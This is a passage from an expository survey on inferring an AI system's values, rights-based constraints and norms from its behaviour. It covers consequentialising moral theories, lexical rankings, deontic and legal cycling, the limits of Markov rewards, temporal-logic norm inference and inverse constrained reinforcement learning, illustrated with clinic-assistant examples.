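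The description may also have to include who acts. Suppose another assistant will open two records unless this one opens one. An assistant under a constraint still refuses, even though this leads to more openings overall. A ranking that counted every opening equally would favor opening the one record, so the assistant's ranking has to count only its own openings. Timing can matter in the same way. If opening one record today would keep the assistant from opening two tomorrow, a constraint still forbids today's opening, so the ranking must treat one opening now as worse than two later. The resulting ranking is specific to one agent at one time. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton points out that several logically distinct rules can produce the same constraint, so a refusal alone doesn't show which of these details belong in the description.

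In 2007, Douglas Portmore gave a general recipe for consequentialising a moral theory, which is to treat whatever is relevant to an act's rightness under the theory as relevant to how good the act's outcome is. *The Asymmetry Argument* (Peterson, 2008) quotes and extends this recipe. According to S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Portmore's reason for consequentialising is that many people find it compelling that we may always bring about the best outcome, but can't accept what utilitarianism implies in particular cases. Consequentialising is meant to keep that idea without those implications.

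Peterson argues that the recipe works for every moral theory. A theory sorts acts into categories such as forbidden, permissible and *supererogatory* (better than duty requires), and we can number the categories in order. In his example, murdering Caesar gets 0, imprisoning him gets 1, and kindly asking him to resign gets 2. These numbers give only an order, though, and an agent facing uncertainty also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another.

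Strict constraints are hard to rewrite as preferences over outcomes. Suppose the assistant assigns a penalty of 1 to each hour of delay and 100 to each unauthorised opening. It would open a record to avoid a delay of 101 hours, which a strict constraint forbids. If no delay exceeds a month, a penalty of 1,000 would make the assistant obey the constraint whenever the outcomes are certain. But an action with a 1% chance of exposing the record would have an expected penalty of only 10, so the assistant would take that chance to save 11 hours. Robert Nozick held that imposing even a slight risk of violating someone's rights already violates them. No finite penalty can express that view, because a higher penalty only lowers the level of risk the assistant will accept.

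The strict constraint violates the continuity axiom of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Peterson drops continuity and gives each outcome a list of numbers instead of one. The assistant compares violations first and looks at delay only to break ties. This ranking is called *lexical* because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then the next. The duty can still be written as a ranking of outcomes, but not as a utility function of the usual kind.

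Peterson prefers a single method that covers all theories, and bases it on a theorem by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. The method uses probabilities to assign values to acts. For example, someone who believes in keeping promises may be only 99% sure of having promised to return a library book today. With two options, Luce's rule is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model, so odds of 99 to 1 would make returning the book 99 times as valuable as keeping it. But someone equally sure of having promised to donate a kidney would get the same numbers, so the numbers measure confidence in a duty better than they measure its importance.

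### Same verdicts, different theories

A rewriting that reproduces every verdict may still change the theory, though James Dreier argues that it doesn't. He holds that two theories with the same verdicts are two ways of writing one theory, because calling an outcome "better" means little more than that we ought to choose it. Schroeder points out that this undercuts Portmore's appeal to the compelling idea that we may choose the best outcome. If "best" just means "what we ought to choose", the idea is only that we may choose what we ought to choose.

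Schroeder thinks many opponents of consequentialism have a good reason to keep goodness and duty apart. His example is a simple view, described by Nozick, that we should maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and more happiness for one creature can make up for less for another. The constraint against sacrificing humans only divides acts into permitted and forbidden ones. So it is natural to call happiness good and to treat the constraint as a limit on how we may pursue it.

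A single ranking hides this difference. Schroeder describes "better-but-wrong" acts, such as a doctor secretly vaccinating children against their parents' wishes. Many people would say this leads to a better outcome than the permissible alternatives but is still wrong. In the rewritten theory, it ranks just below the least good permissible act, next to ordinary failings such as giving slightly too little to charity. Opening the patient's record would also lead to a better outcome, because she would get her appointment sooner, but it would still be wrong. Schroeder suggests that goodness may have a separate role in attitudes such as hope and regret, but the clinic's log records only choices.

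Rewriting duties and rights as preferences over outcomes can also distort the results in practice, because analysts tend to start from the simplest ranking. Health economists compare treatments by the years of healthy life they save, and they could easily adjust the total for how fairly those years are distributed. Christopher Murray considered this adjustment when he worked on the disability-adjusted life year, a standard measure. He cited plenty of evidence that people care about distribution, but left the adjustment out because the evidence conflicted on the details. An auditor who starts with a list of outcomes and adds duties only when the data can't be explained without them could easily miss duties that rarely affect the AI's choices.

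### Theories that no ranking can reproduce

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, denies that the recipe always works. He treats every choice as one between possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could go. A theory counts as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds on which the right options are always the top-ranked ones. He proves that a theory passes this test if and only if it meets three conditions:

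| Condition | What it requires | A theory that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | The same options are right whoever is choosing | Each person must avoid violating rights, even to stop others from violating more |
| No moral dilemmas | At least one option is always right | Violating a right is always wrong, even when every option violates one |
| Dominance | If X is right and Y is wrong in one choice, Y is never right when X is available | An option is right if it produces at least 80% of the wellbeing of the best one available |

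Agent neutrality matters least to an auditor studying a single AI system, who needs only that system's ranking of outcomes to know what it values. Defenders of consequentialising give each agent its own ranking, as we did for the assistant. Brown objects that this leaves no single "good" for everyone to maximise. The theory doesn't settle how an outcome for one agent compares with an outcome for another, so many combined rankings fit it equally well.

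Dilemmas are a more serious problem, because a ranking that puts some option on top makes that option right. Peterson allows for dilemmas by letting the ranking be incomplete or cyclic, so that no option is at least as good as all the others. Brown replies that an incomplete ranking isn't enough. If you promise to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain, you can keep the promise with Salisbury Cathedral as long as no other sight is more impressive, even if it can't be compared with Stonehenge. Likewise, an option that no other option beats is among the best, and a consequentialist has to permit it. A finite set of options always contains one like this if the ranking has no cycles. A cyclic ranking does allow dilemmas, but no utility function can represent it.

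In theories that violate dominance, whether an option is right depends on the menu of available options. Suppose a choice offers outcomes with 100, 80 and 120 units of wellbeing. The 80% rule requires an option to have at least 80% of the wellbeing of the best one available, which here is 96 units, so the outcome with 100 is right and the one with 80 is wrong. If we replace the 120 with 60, the threshold falls to 80 units and both are right. No fixed ranking can give both results, because 100 would have to rank above 80 in the first choice and equal to it in the second. A defender could use a different ranking for each menu, but Brown objects, as he did to rankings for each agent, that nothing would then settle how outcomes on different menus compare.

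### The polite guest

The economist Amartya Sen found that ordinary manners also make choices depend on the menu of options. When a host passes round a bowl of fruit, a guest takes an apple if two remain but takes nothing if only one remains, because it would be rude to take the last.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| Nothing, apple 1, apple 2 | Apple 1 |
| Nothing, apple 1 | Nothing |

These choices violate the *weak axiom of revealed preference* (WARP), which requires an agent who chooses an option from a large menu to still choose it when some of the other options are removed. The guest chooses apple 1 from the large menu but not from the small one. A utility function would have to give apple 1 a higher number than taking nothing on the first menu and a lower number on the second. Katz and Sandroni (2016) apply a version of this axiom to the law in *The Inevitability and Ubiquity of Cycling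 in All Feasible Legal Regimes*.

We can restore consistency by redescribing the guest's options. "Take an apple and leave another" gets 2, "take nothing" gets 1, and "take the last apple" gets 0. These numbers fit both choices. The choices no longer violate WARP, because "apple 1" stood for two different options, and "take the last apple" isn't on the larger menu.

Unfortunately, we can do the same with any choices. The threshold rule produces a cycle among the assistant's three jobs. If we label each job with the alternative it faced, as in "translating when the alternative is debugging", the three comparisons contain six different options, each on only one menu. We can then assign 1 to the three options the assistant chose and 0 to the other three, which removes the cycle. Had the assistant made the opposite choices, we would have swapped the numbers. When no option appears on two menus,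 no choice can violate WARP, so no choice could count against the model. Like a reward function that rewards an agent for whatever it does, the model would also predict nothing about a new menu.

Redescribing outcomes makes testable predictions only if we limit which features can be included before we look at the choices. A model that includes "being the last one" predicts that the guest will take a pear when there are two but leave the last slice of cake, so if he eats the cake, the model is wrong. Likewise, a ranking that includes permission predicts that the assistant in the clinic will open the record once the patient agrees. But someone has to decide which features to allow, and that decision is another normative assumption.

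### Cycles of reasons

Tim Willenken (2012), in *Deontic Cycling and the Structure of Commonsense Morality*, argues that nearly anything recognisable as common-sense morality produces *deontic cycles*, in which a person has stronger reason to do B than A, C than B, and A than C. If he is right, consequentialising fails for the morality that most people hold, even if each agent has its own ranking of outcomes. We would then have to give up either common-sense morality or the view that a rational agent's reasons can't form a cycle.

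A promise can create a cycle of this form. Suppose a clinic has one open appointment. Ben needs it slightly more than Ann does, and Cal slightly more than Ben. But the clinic has promised Ann that Cal won't go ahead of her. If only Ann and Ben are waiting, the clinic has stronger reason to book Ben. If only Ben and Cal are waiting, it has stronger reason to book Cal. If only Ann and Cal are waiting, it should keep its promise and book Ann.

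Two replies to Willenken attribute the cycles to how he describes people's actions. *Action Individuation and Deontic Cycling* (2012) argues that the cycles appear only under an idiosyncratic way of telling one action from another, and disappear under traditional ones. *The Deontic Cycling Problem* (Simkulet, 2014) argues that they result from incomplete descriptions of the cases.

Both replies work well for the clinic. Booking Cal breaks a promise only when Ann is waiting, so booking him in her absence is a different act. The clinic can then rank its options, from best to worst, as booking Cal without breaking the promise, booking Ben, booking Ann, and booking Cal by breaking the promise. This ranking fits all three choices and has no cycle. Unlike the cycle, it also predicts that the clinic will book Ben when all three patients are waiting, since booking Cal would break the promise and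 Ben needs the appointment more than Ann does.

This redescription is more convincing than labelling every option with its menu, because we already had reason to think that breaking a promise matters. Defending Willenken would require a cycle in which the acts differ only in which alternatives were available.

### Cycles in the law

Katz and Sandroni think the law is full of such cases. They show that rules can make a person's choices cycle even if the person's preferences are transitive. In their basic model, the law permits either both options in a given pair or only one. A law-abiding citizen ranks all the options without ties and picks his preferred legal option from each pair.

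One of their examples uses duress, a defence for people who commit a crime under threat of serious injury. A writer would rather join a bank robbery than suffer severe burns, and would rather suffer severe burns than lose a manuscript he has worked on for years. Duress excuses the robbery if the threat is burns, but not if it is the loss of the manuscript.

| Options | Legal | The writer's choice |
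|---|---|---|
| Join the robbery or suffer burns | Both | Join the robbery |
| Suffer burns or lose the manuscript | Both | Suffer burns |
| Join the robbery or lose the manuscript | Only losing the manuscript | Lose the manuscript |

Katz and Sandroni call a legal system *option-stratified* if a single ranking of all possible options determines what is legal. People must take the highest-ranked option available, and may choose freely only among those tied for highest. In their Legal Cycling Theorem, they prove that if a system has at least three options and is option-stratified, no law-abiding citizen's choices can cycle, but if it has at least three options and is not option-stratified, some transitive set of preferences will lead to a cycle.

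The first half has a short proof. Suppose a citizen in an option-stratified system picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Each choice was legal, so the law ranks X at least as high as Y, Y at least as high as Z, and Z at least as high as X. All three must then tie, so the citizen was free to choose each time and followed his own preferences. Those preferences are transitive, so they can't have produced a cycle.

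We could avoid cycles by making the law option-stratified, but it would ignore things that obviously matter. Suppose the law leaves people free to choose between two harmless activities, one worth a million dollars to them and the other worth one dollar. The two must tie in the law's ranking, so if the law lets someone impose a small risk on others to gain the million, it must also allow the same risk to gain the dollar. Even when each of several legal doctrines fits some ranking, combining them can produce cycles. Katz and Sandroni prove that no way of combining them that respects their unanimous verdicts can rule this out.

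An auditor who read the writer's choices as preferences would wrongly conclude that he has no utility function. If she knew the law, she could set aside his choice between robbery and the manuscript, because only one option was legal, and infer his ranking from the two free choices. Katz and Sandroni leave a general method for doing this to future work. An AI system trained to follow rules could likewise have transitive preferences that, combined with what its rules permit, produce cyclic choices.

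We could also remove the writer's cycle by splitting the robbery into "robbery to avoid burns" and "robbery to save a manuscript". Katz and Sandroni object that this would remove every cycle, including genuine ones. The split also leaves gaps in the ranking, because nobody could ever face a choice between robbery to avoid burns and losing a manuscript. An analyst who only wants to describe the choices can fill those gaps with any numbers that keep the ranking consistent, but no behaviour could show that those numbers are right.

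Their last objection is practical. Suppose a gang threatens the manuscript unless the writer commits a crime. He pays them off with money borrowed from a loan shark, can't repay it, and commits a crime because the loan shark threatens to hurt him. He has in effect saved his manuscript by committing a crime, and he can probably claim duress. Relabelling the options leaves this loophole open and makes it harder to see. An auditor therefore has good reason to keep the original labels as well, even if the new ones fit the choices better.

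### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Inverse reinforcement learning normally allows less redescription than the philosophers do, because a Markov reward can't depend on earlier history. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such a reward can capture. In one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward captures it if every acceptable policy is optimal and every other policy is worse. They prove that some sets have no such reward. Their simplest example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

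A smaller example shows why. Suppose an assistant sends a reminder every morning and every evening, by text or by email, and the rule is to use a different channel each time. There are four policies:

| Policy | Morning | Evening | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text | Email | Yes |
| 2 | Email | Text | Yes |
| 3 | Text | Text | No |
| 4 | Email | Email | No |

If the state contains only the time of day, a policy's value is the value of its morning choice plus the value of its evening choice. Policies 1 and 2 together contain one morning text, one morning email, one evening text and one evening email. Policies 3 and 4 contain the same four choices, so the two pairs have the same total value. If policies 1 and 2 are both optimal, policies 3 and 4 must be optimal too, because otherwise their total would be lower. No reward can therefore make only the two acceptable policies optimal.

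These tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became more varied. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

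Adding history to the state solves the problem with the reminders. If the evening state records which channel the assistant used that morning, the reward can be 1 for switching and 0 for repeating. The agent on the grid needs to remember only its last direction. But a rule that depends on the whole past can require a separate state for every possible history, and 20 choices between two actions produce over a million histories. For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so a reward can depend on anything earlier in the conversation.

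Taking history into account doesn't help with lexical rankings. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best ones. They argue that this matters because systems trained on complex tasks rarely find the best policy. They prove that a single reward can combine several goals only as a weighted sum, which rules out nearly all lexical rankings.

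Suppose the clinic's assistant can reach the nurse by email, which takes 60 minutes, or by phone, which takes 10. Its first priority is to avoid opening records without permission, and its second is to save time. The reward function subtracts 1 unit per minute of delay and 10,000 per unauthorised opening. One policy always emails, and another always phones but opens the record once in every 1,000 cases. The lexical ranking puts the email policy first because it never opens a record. But the email policy loses 60 units per case, while the phone policy loses about 20, 10 for the delay and 10 for the occasional opening, so the reward ranks the phone policy higher. With a larger penalty, the same reversal still occurs if openings are rare enough. This is the failure of continuity again, and adding more history to the state doesn't fix it. The reward does correctly rank always phoning and never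 opening the record as the best policy, so the mistake appears only among imperfect policies.

Attitudes to risk are easier to express as rewards. Someone might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce economists' standard formulas for this kind of caution if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned, which the state doesn't usually include. If we ignore discounting and add this running total to the state, we can reward each step by how much it increases the total's utility.

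Skalse and Abate also discuss *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. An office assistant might have a similar rule never to do anything that staff can't undo. The assistant may then delete a file if the office keeps backups, but not otherwise. In any one office, some ordinary reward matches the rule, for instance by penalising deletions where there are no backups. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward matches a modal task in every environment, unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible.

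A record of past actions won't fix this if it doesn't show whether the office has backups. The state would have to include that fact too. An auditor who had watched the assistant only in an office without backups, and left backups out of her model, might infer that it dislikes deleting files. She would then expect it to keep every file in an office with backups, even though its rule lets it delete them freely there.

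## The view that rules and rights should be inferred directly

The office assistant follows the rule that it must never do anything staff can't undo. That rule can be written in one sentence, but a reward that matches it in one office may not match it in another. Some researchers therefore try to infer the rule itself. They look for a *norm* (a statement of what an agent must, may or must not do) that would explain the agent's behaviour.

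Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that a norm can explain behaviour that looks inconsistent. Suppose one carer calls a nurse when a patient is in pain, while another holds the patient's hand. Both are following the norm of attending to people in pain, but an observer who records only their actions would infer two different preferences. People can also read an explicit norm and correct it, which is hard to do with a learned reward.

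Arnold and colleagues add that IRL learns bad behaviour as readily as good. Suppose a trinket is worth $60 to a shopper and costs $30, and a shoplifter who gets caught loses $100. Buying it gains the shopper $30. Stealing it gains $60 minus $100 times the chance of getting caught, so theft pays better if that chance is below 30%. A system trained on such shoppers' choices will learn to steal. This matters more for training an AI than for auditing one, since an auditor wants to find out if the AI steals. Norm inference doesn't solve the problem, because a thief's behaviour is no evidence of a norm against theft.

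### Fitting a norm to behaviour

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, write norms in *linear temporal logic*, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G p | p is true now and at every later step |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| p U q | q will be true at some point, and p is true until then |

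The letters stand for *propositions*, which are statements that can be true or false at each step. The symbol ¬ means "not", so if p is "the record is open", then G ¬p means "never open the record".

Kasenberg and colleagues score a norm by counting the steps they would have to delete from a run for the rest to satisfy the norm, giving later steps less weight. They then subtract the same count for an agent that acts at random. Lower scores are better. Suppose the clinic's assistant never opens the record in 30 steps, while a random agent would open it in 15 of them. If we ignore the weights, "never open the record" scores 0 − 15 = −15. "Either open the record or don't" scores 0 because no behaviour could violate it. The score therefore favours norms that an agent is unlikely to satisfy by chance.

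Their algorithm also selects for short formulas. It keeps every norm that no other norm beats on both length and score, so it may return several.

### A robot that must remember consent

Kasenberg and colleagues tested ordinary IRL on a simulated robot that looks after a sick person. At each step, the person has a 10% chance of consenting to care and a 10% chance of withdrawing consent. Otherwise they give no signal, so the robot has to remember the last one. It should provide care if and only if that signal was consent.

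The state consists of three propositions: whether the robot provided care at the previous step ("care"), whether the person has just consented ("given") and whether they have just withdrawn consent ("withdrawn"). The norm is

G[(given → ((X care) U withdrawn)) ∧ (withdrawn → ((¬X care) U given))]

The arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". The formula requires the robot to provide care from the moment the person consents until they withdraw consent, and then to stop until they consent again. It uses "X care" for the robot's current action because the state records that action one step later.

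The researchers gave this norm to a planner and had it produce 30 runs of 30 steps each. They applied a standard IRL algorithm to the runs and let a robot act on the inferred reward. In each of 500 trials, the robot did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps, either providing care without consent or withholding it when the person wanted it.

Kasenberg and colleagues attribute this failure to missing memory. Acting on a Markov reward requires only the current state, which doesn't include the person's last signal. But the state does include the robot's own last action, and a robot that has behaved correctly so far can use that action as a memory of the signal. It only has to obey any new signal and otherwise repeat its last action. A Markov reward of 1 for each step that follows this policy, and 0 for any other, would produce the right behaviour. However, after a single slip, the robot would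 repeat the mistake until the next signal.

The IRL algorithm may also have failed because it could assign rewards only to the six states, not to actions. The robot's action determines whether the next state records care, while the next signal is random. So if providing care leads to better states on average, it does so whatever the robot's current state. The best policy under such a reward is therefore always to provide care or never to provide it, unless the two tie, and either policy is wrong about half the time. The experiment shows that an overly simple reward can fail badly, but not that every Markov reward would fail. The argument about memory would be correct if the state left out the robot's last action.

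The experiment also doesn't show that norm inference would have done better. The researchers wrote the consent norm themselves instead of recovering it from the robot's behaviour. They say their algorithm could find it in principle, but that a norm this complex would take a long time.

### Adding consent to the state

A defender of IRL can reply that designers should add the person's current consent to the state, just as recording the morning's channel solved the problem with the reminders. Kasenberg and colleagues agree that this would work, but they think the defender is assuming one of three things.

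Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) might handle norms that depend on the past by including history in the agent's state. Designers might choose in advance which facts about the past to include, but knowing which facts matter to a norm is almost the same as knowing the norm, so IRL would have little left to infer. They might instead include the agent's whole history, but then the agent would never be in the same state twice, which makes learning intractable. Finally, the system might work out what to remember while it learns the reward. Kasenberg and colleagues say that norm inference already does this, because their algorithm converts each formula into a small machine that stores exactly the history the norm depends on. They accept that a neural network with a memory might do the same job, but people would find it harder to interpret.

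A language model's state already includes the whole conversation, but an auditor rarely sees the same conversation twice. To learn anything general, she has to describe conversations by features such as "the patient has given permission", which she must either choose herself or train a network to find.

### Finding norms in agents that have none

Kasenberg and colleagues also applied norm inference to agents that only maximised a reward. They gave each cell of a four-by-four grid a random reward and computed the best policy for an agent whose moves went astray 20% of the time. They then inferred norms from 30 runs of this policy, using one proposition per cell, and had a second agent follow those norms. In many of the 50 trials, the second agent earned nearly as much as the first.

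The researchers see this as a strength. They compare it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it does. But the result also means a norm can fit an agent's behaviour well even if the agent isn't following any norm. An auditor who infers "never open the record" has a useful prediction, but she doesn't yet know whether the assistant has such a rule.

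### Inferring constraints from detours

In *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, the analyst assumes she knows the agent's goal and infers only its constraints. She asks which prohibitions would explain why the agent pursues that goal in a roundabout way. Scobee and Sastry (2019) set out the basic method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose the clinic's assistant aims to book appointments quickly. The analyst first works out how an assistant with this goal and no constraints would behave. Scobee and Sastry use a version of the Boltzmann assumption in which the probability of a whole run is proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward. Suppose this unconstrained assistant would open the private record in 60% of runs, ask the nurse in 38% and fax another clinic in 2%.

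The analyst then compares this prediction with what the assistant did, which was to ask the nurse in all 20 runs. Without constraints, the probability of asking the nurse is 0.38 in each run. If the assistant can't open the record, the remaining options have a total original probability of 0.40, so the probability of asking the nurse rises to 0.38 / 0.40 = 0.95. The constraint makes the observed choice 2.5 times as likely in each run, and about 90 million (2.5²⁰) times as likely across all 20.

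In general, if a constraint rules out a share m of what an unconstrained agent would do, and none of N observed runs violates it, it multiplies the likelihood of those runs by

(1 / (1 − m))^N

The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most probability without ruling out anything the agent did. An analyst who applied this literally would forbid everything she hasn't seen, including the fax. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering one state, action or feature at a time. They add whichever constraint rules out the most remaining probability, and stop when the next one would barely improve the match with the agent's behavior. Once the record is off limits, faxes make up 0.02 / 0.40 = 5% of the remaining probability. Forbidding them would multiply the likelihood by less than 3, so the analyst would probably leave them out.

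The fax shows how constraint inference differs from ordinary IRL. According to *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023), IRL doesn't distinguish states an agent avoids because of a constraint from states that are merely unrewarding. The assistant has no reason to send a fax, which is slow. It has a good reason to open the record, which is fast, so its failure to open it needs another explanation.

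Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked across a floor with an obstacle on it. They first used IRL to learn how people crossed the floor when it was empty. The method then correctly inferred from the detours that there was an obstacle in the middle, though it missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and marked three free cells as blocked.

### What the detours depend on

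The factor of 90 million depends heavily on the assumed goal, which is another normative assumption. If the assistant cares little about speed, it might open the record in only 5% of runs even without a constraint. Twenty runs without an opening would then favor a constraint by a factor of less than 3. The factor of 90 million also compares a constraint only with no constraint, and a large finite penalty might fit equally well.

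An auditor can check the assumed goal by watching the agent where the suspected constraint doesn't apply, as Scobee and Sastry did with the empty floor. If the assistant opens the record in 60% of runs when patients have given permission, the estimate is sound.

Even with the right goal, the method can't find constraints that the agent has no reason to violate. In one of Scobee and Sastry's simulations, the agent had to cross a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and one constraint forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. The method didn't find this constraint, because an agent heading right would almost never make that move anyway. Likewise, an auditor who wants to know whether an AI would refuse to do something has to test it in a situation where doing so would help it achieve its goal.

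Other methods don't require a known goal. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) assumes that each constraint limits the average amount of some quantity, so any mixture of safe behaviours is also safe. The method therefore permits only mixtures of the behaviours it has observed. The paper proves that this guarantees safety, which IRL can't do. But an auditor can't tell from a list of behaviours known to be safe which rule makes the others unsafe.

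Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, use demonstrations by experts with different goals to infer the constraints they share and each expert's preferences. An auditor could similarly give one AI many different tasks. If it never opens private records when booking appointments, sending bills or writing letters, its goal in any one task is less likely to be the reason.

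### Taking a constraint to a new setting

The main argument for inferring a constraint rather than a penalty is that the two can lead to different behaviour in new environments. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example like this one. A short path earns a reward of 10 and a longer one earns 9, but an expert always takes the longer path. We can explain this with a constraint against the short path or with a penalty of 1.1, which reduces the short path's value to 8.9. In a new environment where the longer path earns only 8.8, an agent with the penalty takes the short path, while an agent with the constraint still avoids it.

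Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off mathematically in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They found that adding a correction to the reward takes less data than inferring a constraint, but the correction may fail to keep an agent safe in a new environment.

An analyst may not need a special algorithm to find the constraint, though. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proves that for a broad class of constraints, the problem reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The analyst keeps the known reward fixed and uses IRL to learn a cost that she subtracts from it. On five simulated robots, an improved version of this approach did better by most measures than a standard constraint-inference method. The results varied a lot between runs,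 and the two methods used different training algorithms, so Hugessen and colleagues don't conclude that IRL is always better. They also note that the learned cost can still serve as a constraint in a new task. In the example with the two paths, the outcome depends on whether the analyst carries the cost over as a fixed penalty or as a limit.

Even a constraint may not hold unchanged in a new setting. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that these methods recover all the states from which a violation is inevitable, not just the violations themselves. Suppose the clinic's software opens a patient's record ten seconds after anyone clicks on the patient's name, and nobody can cancel this. A careful assistant never clicks on names, so the analyst infers a constraint against clicking. That constraint would be needlessly strict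 in a clinic where users can cancel, and too weak in one where searching for the patient is enough to open the record.

### Soft constraints

Many rules have exceptions. Most people accept that a driver may break the speed limit to get someone to hospital. Researchers call a constraint *soft* if the agent may sometimes violate it, but they use the word in two ways.

Liu and colleagues treat a soft constraint as a budget. Each violation has a cost, and the average cost must stay within the budget. If the clinic allows one unauthorised opening per 100 bookings, the assistant can save its openings for the cases where they help most. With a budget of zero, the constraint is *hard* and the assistant may never open a record without permission.

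Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, treat a soft constraint as a penalty on reward. To find the penalty, they use IRL to infer the reward that fits the agent's behaviour and subtract it from the reward for the task alone. For example, if opening a record is worth 10 for the task, but the assistant behaves as though it were worth −40, the penalty is 50. In their grid simulations, a straight move reduces the reward by 4 and violating a constraint reduces it by 50, so an agent should accept a detour of up to 12 extra straight moves to avoid a violation.

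In a single setting, a penalty for each record opened can produce the same behaviour as a limit on the number opened, since some penalty will usually keep an assistant within any given limit. But the penalty needed changes with the circumstances. If opening a record suddenly saves twice as much time, an assistant with a fixed penalty will open more records, while one with a fixed limit will still stay within it.

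A finite penalty for breaking a rule can't represent a strict right, but it describes some human behaviour well. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) combines learned penalties with a psychological model in which a person's attention shifts at random between considerations, such as the goal and the rules, while preferences build up. The psychological model can also produce context effects, such as the compromise effect, that a fixed utility function can't.

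### Inferring norms and enforcing them

Some recent work on values and norms infers only the values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start from a list of values that matter in some domain. From comparisons and demonstrations, they infer a separate reward function for each value, which represents what it means in that domain, and how much weight each agent gives it. They tested this on simulated firefighters and on drivers in a road network based on Shanghai's. The drivers' values were difficult to infer because they were correlated. For example, if the fastest road is usually also the cleanest, a driver's choices reveal little about whether she wants a fast road or a clean one.

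Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues openly take a consequentialist view and treat an agent's total reward as a weighted sum of named values. The list of values and weights is much easier to read than a single reward, but a weighted sum can't give one value strict priority. Their method could show that an assistant cares a great deal about privacy, but not that it treats privacy as a right.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, enforce explicit duties rather than infer them. A person writes the norm in *deontic logic*, a logic of obligation and permission. For example, the norm might require an agent to have at least a 0.5 probability of reaching its destination without falling into a pit. The algorithm then improves the agent's policy step by step while ensuring it satisfies the norm. It may stop at a policy that no small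 change would improve, even if a better one exists. The method is useful to someone building an AI, but an auditor can't use it to find out which norms an existing AI follows.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, combines enforcing norms with some inference about when they apply. In his system, advisers represent different stakeholders, such as the user and the manufacturer, and judge whether a learning agent has violated a norm. People often have to write the norms by hand, but Alcaraz's algorithm learns from data which reasons suspend a norm and which reinstate it. For example, an emergency might suspend a ban on speeding, and a crowd of children on the road might reinstate it.

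| Work | What people supply | What the method infers |
|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and colleagues | Propositions | A norm |
| Scobee and Sastry | The goal and a list of possible constraints | Which constraints apply |
| Glazier and colleagues | The reward for the task and a list of features | A penalty for each feature |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | A list of values | What each value means and its weight |
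| Alcaraz | Norms | Reasons for and against applying them |
| Makarova and Abbas | The goal and a norm | No norm, only a policy that obeys the given one |

### What it costs to infer rules

Temporal logic can express many norms, which makes the right one hard to find. The consent norm has 15 symbols, not counting brackets. With three propositions and the eight operators that Kasenberg and colleagues allow, there are more than 20 trillion formulas of that length, although many of them mean the same thing. Their algorithm uses *genetic programming*, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best formulas found so far, and they say that it is slow. Faster methods exist for rules that an observer can check within a fixed number of steps, but rules with "never" or "until" may require watching forever. Scobee and Sastry had only about 90 possible constraints on their largest grid, but none of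 those constraints could express the consent norm.

These methods also depend on the propositions or features that people supply. If nobody includes a proposition about permission, the search can't find a norm that mentions it. It might return "never open the record" for an assistant that opens records whenever patients agree. Kasenberg and colleagues admit that a real robot may not have a reliable signal for consent. A patient might nod, hesitate, or say "if you must". They reply that IRL usually needs features too, and that neural networks might learn suitable propositions from raw data, though the resulting norms might be harder to understand.

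Exceptions and conflicts also make rules harder to infer. Suppose the assistant leaves the record closed in 20 ordinary cases, but opens it without permission when a patient has collapsed and the doctor urgently needs to know her allergies. Scobee and Sastry's method would rule out "never open the record without permission", because it rejects any constraint that the agent has violated even once. It could find the same rule with "except in an emergency" added only if someone had included emergencies among the features. Glazier and colleagues' method would infer a finite penalty for opening the record without permission. Kasenberg and colleagues' algorithm could return both the short norm with one violation and the longer norm with none, and the analyst would choose between them.

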